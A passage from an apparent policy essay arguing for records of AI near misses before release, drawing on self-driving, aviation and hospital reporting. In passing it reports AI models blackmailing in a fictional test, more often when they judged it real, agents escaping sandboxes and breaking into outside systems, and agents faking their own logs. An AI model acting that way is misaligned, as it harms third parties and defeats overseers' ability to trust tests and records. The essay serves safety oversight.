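A harm-based rule separates the last row from the rest, although the developer's precautions failed just as completely in the row above it. A barrier-based rule groups those two rows together. The developer's list leaves out the outside company's security because the developer did not build it and had no right to rely on it. The AAIA would count that security as the only remaining defence.

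Counting barriers is little help in classifying failures that don't involve a barrier. A robot whose objective leaves out vases can keep breaking them in simulation without getting past any barrier. A near-miss category based on barriers would therefore capture most side effects and unsafe exploration badly, though it would capture escapes and oversight failures well, since an alarm that nobody answers is a lost barrier. WHO's reportable circumstance fits a lasting fault in the objective better than a near miss does.

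### California's reports on self-driving test vehicles

Self-driving cars already have a long public record of failures before release. Under rules dating from 2014, companies testing them on California's roads reported their *disengagements* each year. The state defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. The reports therefore counted the times a barrier, usually the driver, was needed.

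Companies and researchers criticised the disengagement counts, especially after journalists began ranking companies by them. A car on a quiet suburban road needs fewer takeovers than one in central San Francisco, and companies decided for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety. For 2018, Apple reported roughly one disengagement per mile, and Waymo about one per 11,000 miles. Apple had been counting nearly every takeover, and partway through the year it switched to counting only those it considered important. Readers could not tell how much of the gap came from the software rather than the counting.

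Ranking companies by disengagements also gives them a bad incentive to delay takeovers, since a driver who waits to see whether the car corrects itself may avoid adding to the count. Nor does the count measure severity. A takeover that saved a pedestrian's life counted as one disengagement, the same as a takeover to avoid a traffic cone.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. A hearing paper by the California State Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant update since 2018. The rules expand collision reporting and require data on miles travelled, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The department can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or driving in bad weather when public safety requires it. *California's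 New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, adds that the rules set stricter requirements for *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Collisions are easier to verify than disengagements, and their rate can be calculated from mileage. But a collision gives a later warning than a near miss. A record for other AI systems would need an event that is as easy to verify as a collision but happens earlier. The loss of a barrier nearly meets both requirements.

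### The argument for recording

The case for recording failures in training and testing depends on three premises:

1. These failures share causes with harms that happen after release.
2. Containment or luck kept them from doing harm.
3. Developers and record keepers can document enough of them at an acceptable cost.

If all three premises hold, a record would let developers remove some causes of harm before anyone gets hurt. Each premise holds for only some failures.

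### Whether the causes are the same

The idea that minor events share causes with serious ones is often traced to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he wrote that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers took this to mean they could prevent deaths by reducing the number of small accidents.

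Critics object that nobody can check Heinrich's original records and that the ratio varies between activities. In a hospital study cited by *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 82% of reported incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Under Heinrich's ratio, the figures would be 91%, 9% and 0.3%. A more serious criticism is that common accidents and deadly ones often have different causes. A chemical plant can prevent hundreds of slips on its stairs without making an explosion any less likely.

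However, near misses can share causes with accidents whatever the ratio between them. In 2004 Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested for shared causes separately from the ratio, using events on British railways. They compared 21 types of cause across near misses, events with damage, and events with injuries or deaths. Only three types differed significantly in how often they appeared. This gives the idea some support, though a study with too few events can miss real differences.

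The railway's near misses and accidents both happened in ordinary service, whereas AI tests are often artificial, and a model may behave differently if it recognises one. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave Claude Opus 4 an opportunity to blackmail someone in a fictional company. The model did so in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. All the runs were tests, and the researchers did not control what the model concluded, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the gap suggests that a test can make a model look safer than it is.

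Tests can also make a model look more dangerous, as OpenAI's tests did by leaving out protections that ChatGPT has. A failure rate from a test is therefore a poor estimate of the rate after release, and it can be too high or too low.

The causes may carry over even when the rates do not. Another developer's agent could use the same hole in a widely used sandbox, whatever the first agent believed about its situation. A monitoring team that has learned to dismiss alerts from hacking tests may also dismiss an alert about a real attack. The first premise is therefore most convincing for failed barriers and poor oversight, fairly convincing for faults in an objective that training will not remove, and least convincing for unsafe exploration, which training usually corrects.

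*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a Stanford University paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It argues for reporting *adverse events* (damaging events that a regulator wants to hear about) after an AI system's release, partly because many risks appear only in real use. If so, even a complete record of test failures would miss those risks.

But Gailmard and colleagues also want monitoring after release to improve testing before it, which is easier with records from both stages. When a released agent does damage, an investigator could then check whether the same problem had appeared in testing. After a few years, these checks would also show how often the first premise is true, which nobody can measure while pre-release failures stay private.

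### Containment, luck and harmless failures

People often treat a lucky escape as a success. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in each version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one, and much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

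Near misses also made people take more risks. In another experiment by the same researchers, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive, although the stated odds of damage were the same for everyone.

A developer could easily make the same mistake about a sandbox. If agents have escaped three times and done no damage, staff may conclude that escaping is not very dangerous. OpenAI's staff let a test continue in June 2026 after tracing an alert to it, though this alone does not show that they made this mistake.

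In a 2012 paper with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people became more complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and more cautious when they saw it as one that had almost happened. A record of an AI near miss could encourage caution by stating what would have happened next if the last barrier had failed. For example, the same event could be recorded as "agent contained, no impact" or as "agent one password away from a hospital's records".

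The second premise is false for some test failures, such as when a model steals a fake password that opens only a fake server. Aviation requires a near miss to have had a credible route to an accident, and that rule would exclude these failures. The behaviour may still help predict how the released model will act, but a published failure rate is better suited to that than a near-miss report.

Developers should count the attempts that their barriers stopped, though they need not describe each one. An attempt that the sandbox stops at once can reasonably be seen as a success and left out of a record of failures. But a record of only the barriers that failed would be misleading without that count, because two escapes in 100 attempts are much more worrying than two in 100,000. Desjardin also advises investigators to study what prevented a worse outcome as well as what led up to the event.

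### Too many reports

Broad incident reporting can give a hospital too many reports and still miss most of the harm to patients. According to WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), one large English hospital receives 30,000 reports a year. Reviewing them at an hour each would take about 18 full-time staff. Yet studies have found that reporting systems detect only 7–15% of the events that harm patients.

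WHO says other industries concentrate on reports that reveal something serious, specific or surprising, and limit their number so that someone can review each one properly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares nine safety-critical industries in the US, also warns against thresholds so low that reports overwhelm the system. The routine violations in Safety Gym alone would overwhelm any system that required a report for each one.

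A threshold based on lost barriers would remove nearly all of these:

| What happened | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Every barrier held | A regular total, with the number of test runs |
| At least one barrier failed, and another of the developer's barriers stopped the agent | A short report on the event |
| None of the developer's barriers stopped the agent | A prompt report, followed by an investigation |

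The Safety Gym violations would be reported only as part of a total, or not at all if the robot existed only in simulation. Case 4 would add one to a count, while case 5 would need an investigation. A few people could write and review short reports on the more than 80 losses of control in California's complaint against OpenAI, but nobody could review millions of simulated collisions.

The threshold for a near miss has to be as factual as possible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* describes how US car makers used unclear rules about defects to avoid handing over documents. One company denied that certain problems concerned safety and later recalled cars because of them. The paper also cites research on state laws that exempted stolen data from reporting if it was encrypted. Companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about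 data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

### Tests designed to produce failures

If a developer builds a weak sandbox on purpose to see whether an agent will break out, reporting a breakout as a lost barrier would make no sense.

A written plan of which systems a test may touch would narrow California's exclusion for elicited deception. It would also help identify near misses if it named the barriers that are meant to hold. Breaking out of a deliberately weak sandbox would then count as a test result, while getting past the real firewall behind it would count as a lost barrier. An investigator could compare the plan with the logs without having to decide what the agent intended.

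A developer could still cheat by writing a plan so permissive that the agent could hardly break it. One remedy is a fixed limit that no plan can override. For example, a regulator could count any unauthorised access to a third party's systems as a lost barrier unless the owner had agreed to take part. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

### Confidentiality

Near-miss reports on AI could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* notes that sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning, but that sharing security weaknesses is risky. An account of how an agent escaped a sandbox may contain both kinds of information, and publishing it before other developers have fixed the same hole would be dangerous.

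Aviation deals with a similar problem through confidential reports. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than two million reports since 1975, mostly about events that did not become accidents. NASA runs the system, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Charles Billings, who started the system, also credited its success to pilots' belief that NASA used their reports to improve safety rather than just to count failures.

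The aviation model doesn't always work. American railways have a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined it, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* argues that AI developers would probably be no keener to join, since they compete fiercely and already share little about their models. Labour unions also help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

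Removing a company's name may not hide its identity if only four or five companies could have run the test. But having so few leading AI developers also means that a scheme for the most capable models would need only a few members to cover most of the field, while 23 railway companies are about 3% of their industry. A company might also join to receive warnings from its competitors, provided that only members got them promptly.

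### Whether reporting would discourage testing

If each reported failure brings bad publicity or a fine, a company has a reason to test less, and the record then makes AI less safe. This is the most serious objection about cost because the damage would be hard to see. The record would show no new failures from a company whether it had stopped testing or its agents had stopped misbehaving.

Fear of blame discourages reporting in hospitals, according to WHO. Hospitals cannot avoid mistakes by treating fewer patients, but an AI developer can reduce the number of failures it has to report by running fewer tests. California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars created a similar incentive.

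According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, researchers agree that organisations should not be penalised for reporting their own near misses. This protection should not cover failure to report, or harm to outsiders. Record keepers could also avoid ranking companies by their number of near misses, as the IAEA warns against using INES to compare countries or facilities.

Neither measure fully solves the problem, because journalists can produce rankings from any public figures, as they did with disengagements. Requiring developers to publish the number and type of their test runs would at least reveal when a company reported few failures because it had hardly tested. Requiring a minimum amount of testing would address the incentive more directly, but no definition of a near miss can replace that requirement.

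### Existing proposals for AI

Several proposals contain parts of such a system, although none focuses on failures before release. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes three channels: mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports on events outside the mandatory rules, and reports from the public. It also suggests automatic recorders like those in aircraft and an independent agency to investigate major incidents. But it describes an AI incident as an event in which someone experienced harm, so most contained escapes would not qualify.

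Their recorder is easier to build for a test than for a product that millions of people use, because in a test the developer controls the computers and usually keeps logs already. But the logs need to be stored where the agent can't tamper with them, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own logs.

Gailmard and colleagues would at first require reports only for a narrow set of severe events and leave other reports voluntary. Their suggested starting list includes security breaches and emergent malicious behaviour, both of which can happen before release. To cover tests, the scheme might therefore need to change when the duty to report begins more than which events it lists. Reporting could be mandatory when none of the developer barriers in the table above stopped the agent, and voluntary otherwise.

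*Designing Incident Reporting Systems* recommends letting employees, users and outsiders report near misses. It adds that experts who probe AI systems for weaknesses may need a reporting channel separate from the public's, because some hazards are visible only to them. An outside tester who watches an agent leave a sandbox has seen a hazard the public can't see, and at present may have to rely on the developer to disclose it.

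The near-miss criterion proposed by Gomez and colleagues flagged a platform for AI agents that had left its database exposed, where the actual harm was low but could have been severe. Surprisingly, their criteria as a whole excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers had labelled a near miss. The near-miss criterion also tests for wider effects, which suits diplomats, but a developer's engineers would also want to know about a weakness found only in their own system.

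Collecting reports is easier than using them. WHO writes that healthcare systems often put more effort into gathering and storing data than into using it, and that the overall burden of avoidable harm has not fallen dramatically in a decade. Dixon and Frase point out that US transport accident investigators, by contrast, have traced root causes and turned them into safety rules. A database of AI failures with 80 reports and enough people to investigate them would probably prevent more harm than one with 30,000 reports that nobody had time to read.
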